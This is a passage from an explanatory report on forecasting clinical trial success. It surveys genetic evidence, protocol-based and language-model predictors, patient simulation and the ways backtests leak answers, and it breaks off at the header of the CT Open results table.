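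*Refining the impact of genetic evidence on clinical success* (Minikel, Painter and colleagues, 2024) compared drugs whose target had genetic evidence linking it to the disease with drugs whose target had none. Those with genetic support were 2.6 times as likely to get from Phase 1 to the market. The ratio was higher when researchers were more confident that they had identified the right gene, but the size of the genetic effect made little difference, so a variant with a tiny effect can still point to a good target.

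Even if genetic support makes a programme 2.6 times as likely to succeed, it only slightly improves forecasts across all programmes. Suppose 10% of all programmes win approval and 7% have genetic support. Programmes with support then succeed about 23% of the time, and the others 9%. That difference could easily change the decision on a supported drug. But a model that used only genetic support would have an AUC of about 0.55, because it would give the same forecast to the 93% of programmes without support.

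Genetic evidence also provides little information about whether a particular molecule reaches its target, has tolerable side effects or is given early enough in the disease to help. Two drugs with the same target have the same genetic evidence, even if one is a much better molecule.

### Reading the protocol

A trial's protocol describes who can join, what treatment they get and how researchers will measure the result. These details can change the chance of success even if the drug stays the same.

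Fu, Huang and colleagues published HINT, an influential early neural network for predicting trial success, in 2022. It converts the drug's chemical structure, the disease and the trial's eligibility criteria into lists of numbers, then combines them in a network that represents how they interact. The network is trained to predict whether past trials succeeded, and it outputs a score between 0 and 1.

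The cancer drug review gives HINT's F1 scores as 0.665 in Phase 1, 0.620 in Phase 2 and 0.847 in Phase 3. F1 combines the share of predicted successes that were right with the share of actual successes that the model predicted. It ignores correctly predicted failures, so a model with no skill can still score high. If 74% of trials succeed, predicting success every time gives an F1 of 0.85. A higher success rate in Phase 3 may therefore explain much of HINT's better score there.

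*AI Models for Predicting Clinical Trial Success* also found large differences between diseases. When HINT predicted success, it was right 86% of the time in respiratory disease but 58% in cancer. The paper also reports results on TrialBench, a collection of 23 datasets for training and testing trial models. Models did very well at predicting whether patients would drop out, with F1 scores above 0.95, but scored below 0.50 on approval and on the cause of failure. Good results on operational questions such as dropout evidently don't carry over to the questions a portfolio committee asks.

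HINT needs a public chemical structure, which rules out many drugs. Reinisch, He and colleagues (2024) avoided this requirement in *CTP-LLM* by using only text. They trained GPT-3.5 Turbo, a language model, on 11 parts of each protocol, such as the trial's name, description and recruitment criteria. They left out information that became available only after the trial started, including the number of participants. The model answered "yes" or "no" to whether the trial would lead to the next phase. It was right 67% of the time across all phases and 75% of the time for the step from Phase 3 to approval.

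Those accuracies should be compared with a baseline. Reinisch and colleagues cite earlier estimates that 60–70% of Phase 2 trials and 30–40% of Phase 3 trials fail. At those rates, always predicting the more common outcome would be right 60–70% of the time in either phase. The yes-or-no output also can't be used in a valuation.

The labels have problems too. If a drug reached Phase 3, all its Phase 1 and 2 trials for that disease counted as successes unless they had stopped early. A Phase 2 trial that missed its endpoint would count as a success if the drug advanced because of another trial. Trials in the last phase a drug had reached counted as failures, so trials of drugs still in development could be labelled failures. The researchers also labelled every terminated trial a failure, although they acknowledge that some trials stop early because the drug works.

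*Statistical NLP for Optimization of Clinical Trial Success Prediction in Pharmaceutical R&D* (Doane, 2025) is unusual in this literature because it produced probabilities and scored them. It focused on neuroscience and used BioBERT, a language model trained on biomedical text. Doane planned to train on trials from before 2019 and test on later ones. The labels came from a separate dataset that infers success from several public sources. BioBERT had an AUC of 0.74, against 0.64 for simpler text models, and a Brier score of 0.185.

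Doane reports that this is 40% lower than the squared error of industry benchmarks. That implies a Brier score of about 0.31 for the benchmarks, which is worse than the 0.25 from always forecasting 50%. The benchmarks were probably success rates for a different event from the one the labels recorded. For example, if 70% of the test trials counted as successes, a benchmark forecast of 39% would score 0.31. Always forecasting 70% would score 0.21, and BioBERT's improvement over that would be 12% rather than 40%.

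Language models can also give a probability without any training on trial outcomes. The basic prompt in *CT Open* (2026), a public forecasting challenge, supplies the trial's description, the drug's mechanism, the eligibility criteria and a specific endpoint. It includes instructions to give probabilities that add up to 1, followed by the reasoning. Other versions add the results of similar past trials. These probabilities are not measured frequencies, so their calibration is unknown until they have been scored against the outcomes of many trials.

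### Whether the models use the drug

A model could predict trial outcomes fairly well from the disease, endpoint and comparison treatment while ignoring the drug. Koyun (2026), in *Does Your Trial Simulator Know What the Drug Does?*, tested for this by hiding the drug. The task was to predict the difference in outcomes between the treatment and comparison groups, which is harder than predicting success. The data came from 7,207 completed Phase 2 and 3 trials, split by the date the results appeared.

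Each model made two sets of forecasts, one from the full protocol and one from the protocol without the drug's name, description or any other field that identified it. The table gives the results for 878 comparisons with yes-or-no outcomes, such as whether a patient went into remission. The middle columns show how much each model reduced squared error compared with always predicting the average difference. The last column shows how much of the remaining error disappeared when the protocol identified the drug.

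| Model | Drug hidden | Drug shown | Further error removed by showing the drug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical model trained on the registry | 30% | 21% | −12% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 46% | 57% | 20% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 29% | 35% | 8% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 36% | 40% | 8% |

The registry model did worse when its input included the drug, and with other text encodings the effect was at best about zero. Having the same molecule in the training data didn't help. Claude Sonnet 5 clearly did better when given the drug, but it achieved most of its accuracy without that information. For the two smaller language models, the gain was barely distinguishable from zero.

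Sonnet also seems to have used information about the drug sensibly. When Koyun swapped the treatment and comparison groups, the predicted difference changed sign in 86% of cases. Substituting an unrelated drug, such as the allergy medicine loratadine, made the forecasts worse than hiding the drug.

The test understates how much the drug matters, because the rest of a protocol gives clues to the drug's identity. With the drug hidden, Haiku guessed its class correctly 45% of the time and the exact drug 21% of the time. So the 20% for Sonnet measures what knowing the specific drug adds to what the protocol already implied. Some of that 20% could come from memorized results, since almost all the trials predate the Claude models' training cutoffs.

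This gives companies a reason to use such models differently from how vendors often present them. A model that has learned about endpoints and eligibility criteria can help improve a trial's design, but it is much less useful for choosing between two drugs for the same disease if their protocols look alike. According to Koyun, nobody had run this test on HINT, CTP-LLM or the other models that predict success, so it is unclear how much of their accuracy comes from information about the drug.

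A forecast of the drug's effect can be turned into a probability of success, much as in the assurance calculation, but only if its uncertainty is accurately stated. Sonnet's 90% intervals averaged 23 percentage points wide and contained the actual difference only 70% of the time. Suppose a trial needs an observed benefit of 7.8 points to succeed, and Sonnet predicts 15 points with an interval of average width. Assuming normally distributed errors, the chance of success is 85% if the interval has 90% coverage, but 74% if it has 70% coverage.

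Protocol models are likely to fail when success depends on facts outside the protocol. Doane notes that the BioBERT model is not given the drug's results from earlier trials, which experts easily take into account. When a drug has a new mechanism, the protocol may name its target, but the model has no outcomes to link to it. A language model may at least draw on the published biology.

### Simulating patients

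Vendors use "virtual patient" for several different things. In a mechanistic simulation, equations describe how the body absorbs the drug, how the drug acts on its target and how that changes the disease. The modeller then

1. creates virtual patients by varying quantities such as tumour growth rate within plausible ranges, and keeps those who would meet the trial's eligibility criteria;
2. runs the equations for each patient with the new drug and with the comparison treatment;
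3. converts the results into the trial's endpoint;
4. repeats the trial many times with new patients, and counts how often the difference is significant.

The share of simulated trials that reach significance is a probability of success only if the model's equations are right. In an invented example, 98% of simulated trials succeed, but the company thinks there is a 40% chance that the target plays no part in the disease, in which case a trial would succeed 2.5% of the time. The overall chance of success is then 0.6 × 98% + 0.4 × 2.5%, or about 60%. Adding virtual patients doesn't reduce the uncertainty about whether the model is right. VPH Institute's *In silico trial predict phase 3 clinical trial result* describes a simulation of a three-year lung cancer trial with 5,000 virtual patients. Using that many makes the simulated result precise, even if the model's biology is wrong.

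Few mechanistic models connect a drug's target to a patient's survival. *Predicting survival in prospective clinical trials using weakly-supervised QSP* does this by matching virtual lung cancer patients to real trial patients with similar tumours, then using the real patients' survival to train a statistical model. The paper reports accurate predictions of hazard ratios (the death rate with one treatment divided by the rate with another) for treatment that was not in the training data. The link between tumours and survival still comes from existing drugs, so it may not hold for a drug that prolongs life without shrinking tumours.

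*PIONEER* (2026) combines the two approaches for trials that are already running. A growth equation predicts the size of each patient's tumours, and a statistical model covers events such as death. The forecast starts with a wide range based on biology and past patients, and the range narrows as trial data arrive. The forecast could inform a decision to stop a trial early, but it can't fully inform the decision to start one. In a blinded trial, the company also would not normally see the results by treatment group.

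Mechanistic simulation is arguably the best method for predicting the effects of drugs with new mechanisms, since it can in principle work out the effect of a drug unlike any before it. But the modeller has to assume that the target drives the disease, which is often what the trial is meant to test.

The MRCT Center (2026), which works on the conduct of clinical trials, defines a digital twin as a computational model that predicts the course of disease in one specific patient. AI-generated twins typically learn from historical patient data rather than from biological mechanisms. For example, a twin for amyotrophic lateral sclerosis described in slides from the MRCT Center (2025) models the disease only at the level of clinical data. Such twins mostly predict how a patient would do *without* the new drug. The vendor Unlearn, for instance, reports that its model predicted the control arm of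 a cancer trial called BREAKWATER without training on that trial. Such predictions can make a trial more efficient, but they don't show whether the drug will work.

Other systems emulate trials with the medical records of people who already take the drug. *Mayo Clinic tests AI to predict drug efficacy for heart failure*, from Becker's Hospital Review, reports that researchers used records from nearly 60,000 patients to emulate 226 completed Phase 3 trials of 17 drugs. The emulations were right about all 17 drugs, but only seven had shown a benefit, so always predicting "no benefit" would have been right for ten. RAPS describes a similar system, TRIALSCOPE, which reproduced the hazard ratio of a pancreatic cancer trial after earlier work on lung cancer. Emulation is promising for finding new uses for existing drugs, but it can't be used for a drug that no one outside a trial has taken. It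 can also give wrong results if doctors prescribe the drug to healthier patients for reasons missing from the records.

A newer approach is to train a generative model on human physiology and represent a treatment as an extra input. *Simulating clinical interventions with a generative multimodal model of human physiology* (2026) compared such a model's predictions with published trial results on 41 endpoints. The model predicted the right direction for all 41, but this is a weak test for drugs such as statins and blood pressure medicines, whose usual effects are well known. The predicted average fell inside the published 95% confidence interval for 30 endpoints, while about 39 would be expected if the predictions matched the true effects. The misses included the highest doses of statins and of GLP-1 drugs, which treat diabetes and obesity. If a model predicts poorly for a higher dose of a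 familiar drug, a company should be cautious about using it for an unfamiliar one.

### How much vendors disclose

Commercial vendors make broader claims than these papers and give less detail. According to the headline of *The startup QuantHealth claims it can predict how any patient will respond* (Buntz, 2026), the company's claim extends to novel therapies. Medical Design Sourcing reports that QuantHealth's data cover more than 350 million patients, 100,000 molecules and 180,000 trials. These figures show how much data the company has, but not how it predicts a patient's response to a new molecule.

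Phase Advance uses a mechanistic model. Its chief executive, Tawanda Gumbo, told Drug Discovery News that the company models biology from reactions inside cells up to whole populations and uses AI to speed up the computation. A model with so many levels needs a very large number of values, and researchers have measured only some of them in people. The rest have to come from animals, laboratory experiments or assumptions, and a buyer would need to know the source of each value.

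According to KSL, BioinvestGPT says it uses DNA sequencing to simulate a body that fits a trial's eligibility criteria, then tests a model of the drug on it. In *Prospectively validated augmented intelligence for disease-agnostic predictions of clinical success* (Lovetrue and Lovetrue, 2022), BioinvestGPT's founders described an earlier "virtual patient" as a functional reconstruction of human physiology and disease. Neither description is specific enough for an outsider to rebuild the simulation. By contrast, Koyun released the data, code, prompts and individual model outputs, so other researchers can rerun the test with the drug hidden.

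A forecast from a secret method can still be accurate, and a company can score a vendor's probabilities without seeing the equations. But if the vendor demonstrates its system on completed trials, outsiders who can't inspect the method can't tell whether the developers adjusted it until it matched the known results.

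## How a backtest can give away the answer

A backtest scores a forecasting method on trials whose results are already known. Backtesting is fast because a registry holds thousands of old trials whose outcomes anyone can look up, whereas a forecast for a new Phase 3 trial may take years to check. But the method has to forecast each old trial as if nobody knew the outcome, which is hard to arrange. Leakage is information about the outcome that reaches the forecaster in a backtest but would not have been available when a real forecast was made.

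The answer can leak into a backtest through registry fields that the sponsor edited after the trial ended, a language model's training data, other trials of the same drug, or a search tool that returns pages published after the forecast date. Even without leakage, a backtest can mislead if it covers only trials that posted results, because those trials may not be typical.

Fezzi measured several of these effects in an audit published in November 2026, using 2,366 Phase 3 cancer trials with results on ClinicalTrials.gov. Fezzi trained a decision-tree model on the 1,691 trials that started by 2015, then tested it and four language models on the 675 that started later. The models had to forecast whether each trial would run to completion, and 509 of the 675 did.

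### Registry fields that change after the trial

When a sponsor registers a trial, it enters the number of patients it plans to enrol. After the last measurement for the primary endpoint, it has to enter the number who actually joined, according to Florida State University's *Clinical Trial Registration Data Elements*. If the trial stopped early, that number includes only the patients who had joined by then, so a low figure partly reflects the stop.

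The median completed trial in the test set enrolled 102% of its planned number, and the median stopped trial enrolled 47%. Ranking the trials by this ratio alone gives an AUC of 0.755, compared with 0.716 for the tree model, which also had the disease, treatments, sponsor type and other fields. Ranking them by planned enrolment, the only enrolment figure available when making a real forecast, gives 0.455, which is no better than guessing.

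Without the enrolment field, the tree's AUC fell to 0.556, so about three-quarters of its apparent skill came from a number that sponsors entered after the outcome. The language models' AUCs fell by only 0.024 to 0.051. An evaluator who gave both kinds of model the current registry record would overrate both, but would overrate the tree by much more.

Fezzi found that other late edits gave the language models no measurable benefit. That is reassuring for forecasts of completion, but a forecast about the primary endpoint depends on another field that researchers edit. Holst, Haslberger and colleagues (2023), in *Frequency of multiple changes to prespecified primary outcomes of clinical trials*, checked the registry histories of 1,746 randomised trials at German university medical centres. In 23%, the primary outcome changed after the trial had started. About 9% had a change between completion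 and publication, and 8% had one after publication. If researchers promote a secondary measurement because it turned out well, a backtest on the current record will test forecasts of an endpoint that they chose for its success. The published paper rarely reveals such changes. Of 161 trials with a change, only 2 had it disclosed there.

### Outcomes that the model remembers

Restoring the original record doesn't help if a language model's training data included the outcome. To find out how often the models could identify the trials, Fezzi gave them each trial's design without its title, registry number or enrolment, and asked for the registry number. Nobody can work out an eight-digit number from a trial's design, so a correct answer is strong evidence that the model had memorised it.

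| Model | Training cutoff | Trials with exact number recalled | AUC, 675 test trials | AUC, 136 later trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | June 2026 | 69% | 0.899 | 0.722 |
| GPT-5.5 | 1 December 2025 | 63% | 0.844 | 0.647 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | March 2026 | 43% | 0.828 | 0.590 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Not stated | 46% | 0.716 | 0.574 |

A model's training cutoff is the date its training data end. All the AUCs are for forecasts without enrolment. Asking the models whether they recognised a trial was useless, because each answered yes for at least 89% of the trials.

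The models had also memorized trial outcomes, though imperfectly. When they gave a definite outcome from memory, it was right 72% to 87% of the time. They classified too many trials as stopped. Of the trials Claude classified this way, 30% had completed, compared with 53% for DeepSeek.

Given only a trial's number and title, every model came within 0.016 of the AUC it had with the design, so the rest of the design added almost nothing. Memory may not explain the whole score, because a title usually names the drug and the disease, and a model can legitimately use what it learned about those. Claude still had an AUC of 0.819 on the 178 trials that no model could identify. But a model may have memorized a trial without its number, so memory may have raised this score too.

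A vague memory is enough to distort a Brier score. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, describe a contaminated forecast *p* as a mixture of the honest forecast *h* and the outcome *y*:

p = (1 − w)h + wy

Suppose a model's forecast is a weighted average of *h*, the honest forecast it would make without remembering the result, and *y*, the remembered outcome (1 for success, 0 for failure), with weight *w* on the outcome. The forecast's error is (1 − w)(h − y), so its squared error is (1 − w)² times that of the honest forecast, a reduction of w(2 − w). For example, if the honest forecast for a successful trial is 40%, its squared error is 0.36. With a weight of 0.5, the forecast becomes 70% and the squared error falls to 0.09, a reduction of three-quarters. The absolute reduction is largest for surprising results, which companies would most like to foresee.

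To test this, Zhang and Stadie trained two copies of a model on news-style documents about the same forecasting questions, but removed the outcomes from one copy's documents. One document per question improved the Brier score by about 0.01, and 64 documents improved it by 0.063. The best model in Li and colleagues' test beat the base rate by only 0.033, so in a backtest the effect of memory could easily be larger than the real skill.

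Telling a model to ignore information from after a cutoff date works only partly. In *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), researchers instructed nine models to use only information from before 2023. Without the instruction, the models did much better on questions whose answers could have been in their training data, and the instruction removed only 48% of that advantage. The models' written reasoning almost never mentioned later events, so reading it would not have exposed the problem.

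Asking a model what it knows is also unreliable. In *LLMs Don't Know What They Know*, Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5 multiple-choice questions about past US economic data, on which guessing would be right about 27% of the time. GPT-5 was right 76% of the time but claimed to know only 38% of the answers. An instruction to answer as of a past date cut its claims of prior knowledge from 39% to 1% but hardly changed its accuracy.

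### Splitting trials by date

An evaluator can try to exclude memory by testing only on recent trials, but the result depends on which date defines "recent". Evaluators often use the date when a trial posted its results. Split this way, Fezzi's data seem to show that the language models' scores don't come from memory. Without enrolment, Claude's AUC was 0.915 on trials that posted results by 2022 and 0.886 on those that posted from 2025 on. The tree can't rely on memory, and its AUC with enrolment fell from 0.789 to 0.550. On this split, the newest trials seem harder and Claude's steady score seems to reflect skill, but splitting by another date could give a different result.

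Neither conclusion follows. All 675 trials had reached their primary completion date before Claude's training cutoff, so no group could show whether it was relying on memory. Claude recalled the exact number of 66% of the newest trials. The tree's score fell because low enrolment no longer gave away which trials had stopped. Stopped trials in the newest group had run for longer and had enrolled a median of 358 patients, compared with 63 in the oldest group. Enrolment alone gave an AUC of 0.739 on the oldest trials and 0.490 on the newest.

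A result can also appear in a press release, a conference poster or a company's accounts years before its posting date. For the forecasting challenge *CT Open*, researchers spent two to four hours per trial checking 50 trials by hand for early results. They found one blurry photograph of a poster on LinkedIn, which their automated search had missed.

A question is a fair test of a model only if its outcome first became public after that model's training cutoff. In their prediction-market test, Li and colleagues treated questions resolved after June 2025 as unseen by every model, but they list Claude Sonnet 4.6's cutoff as January 2026. Some of that model's small advantage over the base rate may therefore come from outcomes in its training data.

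Ignoring differences between models' training cutoffs tends to favour the newest model. In *CT Open*, Claude Opus 4.5 beat both GPT-5 and o3-mini on four of six measures when tested on trials whose outcomes it could have seen in training. On a later set that its training data could not have covered, it trailed both on four of six. Some of the margins were tiny, so this is only suggestive. *WorldReasoner* (2026) reports a similar problem in general forecasting. Removing questions that opened before a model's cutoff barely affected GPT-4o (cutoff October 2023) but greatly changed which results could fairly count for GPT-5.4 (cutoff August 2025).

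Published cutoffs are also approximate. Qian and colleagues found that Llama-3.3-70B's knowledge of economic data fell to chance after mid-2021, although its stated cutoff is December 2023. An error in that direction only excludes trials that could have been used, but a model that knows about events after its stated cutoff is a bigger problem. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) got a version of GPT-4o with a stated cutoff of October 2023 to give the date of a November 2023 summit, though it may have guessed. They point out that a model's release date is a safe limit, as long as nobody adds newer information to its instructions.

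### Trials that finished after the cutoff

For a cleaner test, Fezzi found 136 other cancer trials whose registry status first changed to completed or terminated on or after 1 December 2025, GPT-5.5's cutoff. Fezzi gave the models each record as it stood just before the change, without enrolment. Their AUCs ranged from 0.57 to 0.72, and only those of Claude and GPT-5.5 were clearly above chance. Claude's AUC was 0.156 higher than the tree's, but the 95% interval for the difference ran from −0.007 to 0.305.

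Claude's fall from 0.899 to 0.722 could reflect the loss of memorized outcomes or a harder set of trials, and comparing scores before and after a cutoff can't separate the two. Scores can also fall because training data is legitimately more informative about events close to the cutoff than about later ones. Zhang and Stadie scored five leading models only on questions resolved after the models' cutoffs, and four still did significantly worse on the later half. A steady score doesn't prove that a test is free of leaked answers either, because something else can offset the effect of losing memorized outcomes or facing harder trials.

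Fezzi therefore compared models with different training cutoffs on the same trials. Claude's training data could have covered trials that finished between December 2025 and June 2026, but GPT-5.5's could not. If Claude ranked trials better because it had memorized their outcomes, its lead should have been largest on those trials. Instead, its lead in AUC was 0.010 on those 93 trials and 0.237 on the 43 that finished in July 2026 or later, which neither model's training data could have covered. The difference of 0.227 has a 95% interval of 0.042 to 0.447. Two comparisons with Gemini found differences in the same direction, but less clearly.

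This is evidence that memory does not explain why Claude ranks trials better than GPT-5.5. But all three comparisons depend on the same 43 trials, only nine of which stopped, so the lead of 0.237 is probably partly luck. Training data also tend to include little from the last months before a cutoff, so they may have left out many of the outcomes Claude could have seen.

On general forecasting questions, similar comparisons have found signs of memory. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* compares DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5.1 on questions from late 2024, a period that only DeepSeek's training data covered. DeepSeek's Brier score was 0.136 and GPT-5.1's was 0.204, although the two were about equally accurate on questions that neither had seen. Zhang and Stadie compared GPT-5.5 with forecasts that older models had made in real time, and found that its advantage dropped by 0.078 at its December 2025 cutoff.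 They found no significant drop for three other models at their cutoffs. The trial data may show fewer signs of memory because a change of status in a trial registry gets much less coverage than an election or a war.

### Completion, efficacy and the base rate

Even if the backtest had not given away any answers, an AUC of 0.722 would be weak evidence that Claude can pick drugs that work, because it forecast whether trials would be completed. Lack of efficacy was a stated reason for stopping only 15.7% of the 434 stopped trials in Fezzi's main dataset, compared with 28.1% for recruitment problems. Only 35 of the 136 later trials stopped. For the nine that stopped in July 2026 or later, the stated reason was an interim analysis in one case and the sponsor's decisions, money, recruitment or drug supply in the others.

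Fezzi also rescored the main test with stricter definitions of failure, which remove some of the stopped trials and so raise the base rate of completion. The last three columns give Brier scores, for forecasts made from the full record:

| Stops that count as failures | Trials | Completed | Constant forecast | Claude | Claude after Platt scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 675 | 75.4% | 0.193 | 0.101 | 0.091 |
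| Those not citing recruitment, money or administration | 578 | 88.1% | 0.106 | 0.099 | 0.068 |
| Only those citing lack of efficacy | 541 | 94.1% | 0.057 | 0.089 | 0.041 |

Claude's AUC stayed between 0.904 and 0.931, but its uncorrected probabilities went from much better than the constant forecast to clearly worse. Its average forecast for the 675 trials was a 66% chance of completion, which was already too low, and the gap widened as the base rate rose.

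### Test sets that are not typical

Every trial in Fezzi's main test had posted results. In a hypothetical set of 100 trials, 50 succeed, and sponsors post results for 45 of the successes but only 25 of the failures. The success rate among posted trials is 45 out of 70, or 64%. A forecaster who correctly expects half of all trials to succeed would look 14 percentage points too pessimistic, and a model trained on the posted trials would be too optimistic about new ones.

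Limiting a backtest to questions that have already been settled can reveal their answers. Suppose an evaluator in 2026 collects old questions of the form "Will the FDA approve this drug by the end of 2030?" and keeps only the settled ones. A "no" usually can't be final until the end of 2030, so almost every question left has the answer "yes". Paleka and colleagues found this flaw in at least 3.8% of the questions in one widely used forecasting dataset and at least 10% of those in another. They propose keeping a question only if every possible answer could have been confirmed by the time of the test.

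### Other trials of the same drug

Trials of the same drug tend to have similar outcomes. If an evaluator assigns trials to the training and test sets at random, a model can learn that trials mentioning a certain drug usually stop, then use the drug's name to predict outcomes in the test set. Fezzi found that a simple text model had an AUC of 0.667 with random assignment, but 0.597 when all trials from a drug programme were kept in the same set. Information shared between trials in the same programme thus accounted for about 40% of the model's apparent skill above chance.

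A backtest can also leak the answer when the training set includes later trials of a drug in the test set. If the test set contains a drug's Phase 2 trial and the training set contains its Phase 3 trial, the existence of the Phase 3 trial shows that the company decided to continue. A model that forecasts phase transitions can get that case right from this fact alone.

### Search tools that return later pages

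Some forecasting systems search the web before they answer. In a backtest, evaluators usually limit the search to pages from before the forecast date, but the date filters are unreliable. In *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) tested these filters on about 390 resolved questions. For 41% of the questions, Google returned at least one page that revealed the answer, and DuckDuckGo did so for 55%. Given pages with strong leaks, a language model had a Brier score of 0.108 (lower is better). Given clean pages, it scored 0.242, about the same as without any search.

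Some of the pages had an early date but contained newer text or a sidebar with recent headlines. Others had the wrong date. The forecaster can also guess that a drug failed if the search returns the company's current list of drugs in development and the drug is no longer on it.

Screening the pages for later facts helps, but some slip through. In *OracleProto* (2026), 1.37% of a random sample of 10,000 search results that had passed the filter still contained a later fact. If a forecast draws on 50 results and the leaks are independent, about half of all forecasts will include at least one. Screening also doesn't change the order of the results, which can reflect later events. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" with a date limit of December 2018, the results prominently featured the city's virology institute, which only became world-famous later. A search for an old class of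 drugs may likewise put the drug that eventually succeeded at the top.

The reliable method is to save the search results while the question is still open. Tao, Li and Fan (2026) did this for 150 prediction-market questions in *ForecastGym*. After the outcomes were known, they repeated the searches for 60 of the questions with date filters on, and one search service's results all but revealed the outcome for 92% of them. Gemini scored 0.080 with that service's filtered pages and 0.224 with pages that another service had returned before the outcomes were known.

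### Good scores without independent skill

A forecasting system can also score well by copying human forecasts. Analysts publish odds on prominent trials, and prices on prediction markets are public. If a system has read them, matching human accuracy shows only that it can find a good forecast. Paleka and colleagues suggest giving every system the human forecast and measuring how much the system improves on it.

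The best score in a large comparison may come from a model that made extreme forecasts and got lucky. Suppose 20 test trials all involve drugs with the same target. There is a 50% chance that the target matters and all 20 succeed; otherwise all 20 fail. A forecaster who reports these odds gives each trial 50% and gets a Brier score of 0.25 either way (lower is better). A vendor with two models, one that always forecasts 90% and one that always forecasts 10%, is certain to have one that scores 0.01. Yet either model would average 0.41 across many such targets. Testing on several separate periods and many unrelated targets makes this kind of luck less likely to last.

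### A backtest procedure

An evaluator can avoid most of these problems by working in this order:

1. **Restore each record.** For a decision to start a trial, use the first registered version; for a later decision, use the version from that day. ClinicalTrials.gov keeps every version, and Carlisle (2022), in *Analysis of clinical trial registry entry histories*, describes a free tool that downloads them. Other registries are harder to use: according to *Aggregating and analysing clinical trials data from multiple public registers*, only ClinicalTrials.gov supplies past versions directly. Then test whether the change in any field predicts the outcome by itself, as the change in enrolment did.
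2. **Date each outcome by its first public mention.** Search news, conference abstracts and company reports as well as the registry. Count a trial as unseen only if its outcome appeared after the model's release, or at least a few months after its stated cutoff. Include trials that never posted results in the registry if their outcomes are available elsewhere. If the system searches the web, give it only pages saved before the outcome.
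3. **Probe recognition.** Give the model the restored design and ask for the registry number. Score the trials it can name separately, and treat any score on trials from before the cutoff as an upper limit on skill.
4. **Keep each drug's trials on one side of the split.** This applies to the data for a calibration correction as well as to the training data.
5. **Compare the forecasts with a matching base rate.** Calculate it only from trials that had ended by the forecast date.

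The evaluator should also record the exact model version and run the model more than once. Google began answering requests for one Gemini model with a newer one between Fezzi's two rounds of testing, which were days apart, and the AUC rose from 0.815 to 0.868. In six identical runs on 150 trials, DeepSeek's forecast jumped between 0% and 100% for 21% of the trials.

Few trials are left after these steps, and the newest models have the fewest. For Claude Opus 5.5, Fezzi had 43 trials from after the cutoff, and the 95% interval for its AUC ran from 0.69 to 0.94. Testing the model's calibration would take several times as many trials. The company can only wait for more trials to finish, so it may as well record the forecasts before they do.

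## Forecasts recorded before the results were known

An advance test scores forecasts recorded before anyone outside the trial knew the result. This rules out the leaks that can spoil a backtest, but the test can still mislead if the forecaster chooses which forecasts other people see.

### What a credible record needs

A forecast needs a date that the forecaster can't change. In August 2026, researchers posted a preprint about a simulation of VESALIUS-CV, a trial of the heart drug evolocumab. Yesil Science's *AI accurately predicted a major heart drug trial* (2026) reports that their "locked" model predicted a hazard ratio of 0.78 for major cardiovascular events, with a 95% interval from 0.70 to 0.87, and that the trial found 0.75. The match is close, and a correct number is more informative than a correct yes-or-no forecast. But the preprint contains both the forecast and the result, and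 Yesil Science mentions no earlier public record, so readers have to trust the researchers about when they locked the model. Most forecasters would also have expected a benefit, because evolocumab blocks PCSK9, a target that drugs had already shown to matter in heart disease.

Publishing forecasts is the simplest way to establish their date. A vendor that sells forecasts may prefer to publish a hash, a short code calculated from the file containing them. Changing one character of the file changes the hash, so a customer who later receives the file can check that it hasn't changed since the vendor published the hash.

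A hash doesn't show what other files the vendor wrote. Six trials that can each succeed or fail have 64 possible sets of results. A vendor could write one file for each set, publish all 64 hashes, and later release only the file whose forecasts were all correct. The record therefore has to list every forecast, and outsiders need to know from the start how many it contains.

Selective reporting can happen without dishonesty. If ten start-ups each forecast six trials by flipping coins, any one of them has an 11% chance of getting at least five right, but there is a 69% chance that at least one of the ten will. Probably only a start-up that scored this well would tell a journalist about its forecasts.

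Vendors can also improve their scores by choosing which trials to forecast. The evaluator should set the selection rule in advance, such as every Phase 3 trial in a disease area that is listed in the registry as due to finish within a year. If a system can't handle some kinds of drug, the vendor should list those exclusions before the results arrive. If a trial's results are never reported, the evaluator should keep it on the list, marked as unresolved, so readers can see how many results are missing.

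The evaluator has to commit to a scoring method and a comparison forecast when the forecasts are recorded. Each forecast should be a probability, since "likely to fail" could mean a 40% or a 5% chance of success. If the developers change the model after a badly wrong forecast, the new version needs a new forecasting record.

### CT Open's quarterly challenges

*CT Open*, a public forecasting challenge designed by researchers at the University of California San Diego and the publisher Elsevier, comes close to meeting these conditions. It runs four times a year. Two or three months before each deadline, the organisers publish questions about randomised drug trials that are likely to report soon. Anyone can submit predictions, using any method and data. After the deadline, the organisers wait three months and score only the questions on trials whose first public results appeared during that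 time. Participants can't choose the trials or know in advance which ones will be scored.

The difficult part is showing that no result was public before the window opened. The organisers use this procedure:

1. GPT-5.2 searches the web for any result from each trial. This step cuts a pool of more than 10,000 trials to about 2,000.
2. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 each search for results from before the window. If either finds one, the organisers drop the trial. They also drop it if neither model finds a later result.
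3. A separate search engine looks for the trial by title, by registry number and by a rewritten description, with up to 100 pages for each search. Another program checks four databases of papers and preprints.
4. Software works out when each page appeared and uses the earliest date if there are several. GPT-5 then checks whether the page describes the same trial and whether it reports a result. One early result is enough to remove the trial.

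A result can be a partial finding in a press release, a conference abstract, a blog or a company's accounts. The organisers checked the remaining trials against Embase, a subscription database, and found no earlier results. They also searched by hand for earlier results from 50 of the trials. They judged that 49 had none and were unsure about the other, which had a blurry poster on LinkedIn.

The paper concludes that the procedure is at least 98% accurate, but this is too strong because one doubtful trial in 50 is consistent with a true error rate of about 0.1% to 11%. Even if a few trials in every hundred were contaminated, the procedure would still be a large improvement on date-filtered web searches.

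The first live challenge was Summer 2026, with a deadline of 31 May and a leaderboard due in early September. The scores in the paper come from two earlier sets of questions, on trials with no public results before 31 January or 31 August 2025. The organisers ran the models after those results were out, so the scores are from careful backtests rather than forecasts made in advance.

Most questions are of two types. Superiority questions ask whether the treatment did significantly better than the comparison on a given measurement. Endpoint questions ask whether the trial, or at least one group in it, met an endpoint. The table shows balanced accuracy, which is the average of the accuracy on questions whose correct answer is "yes" and the accuracy on those whose correct answer is "no", so always answering "yes" scores 50%.

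| Method | Winter 2025, endpoint | Winter 2025, superiority | Summer 2025, endpoint | Summer 2025, superiority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
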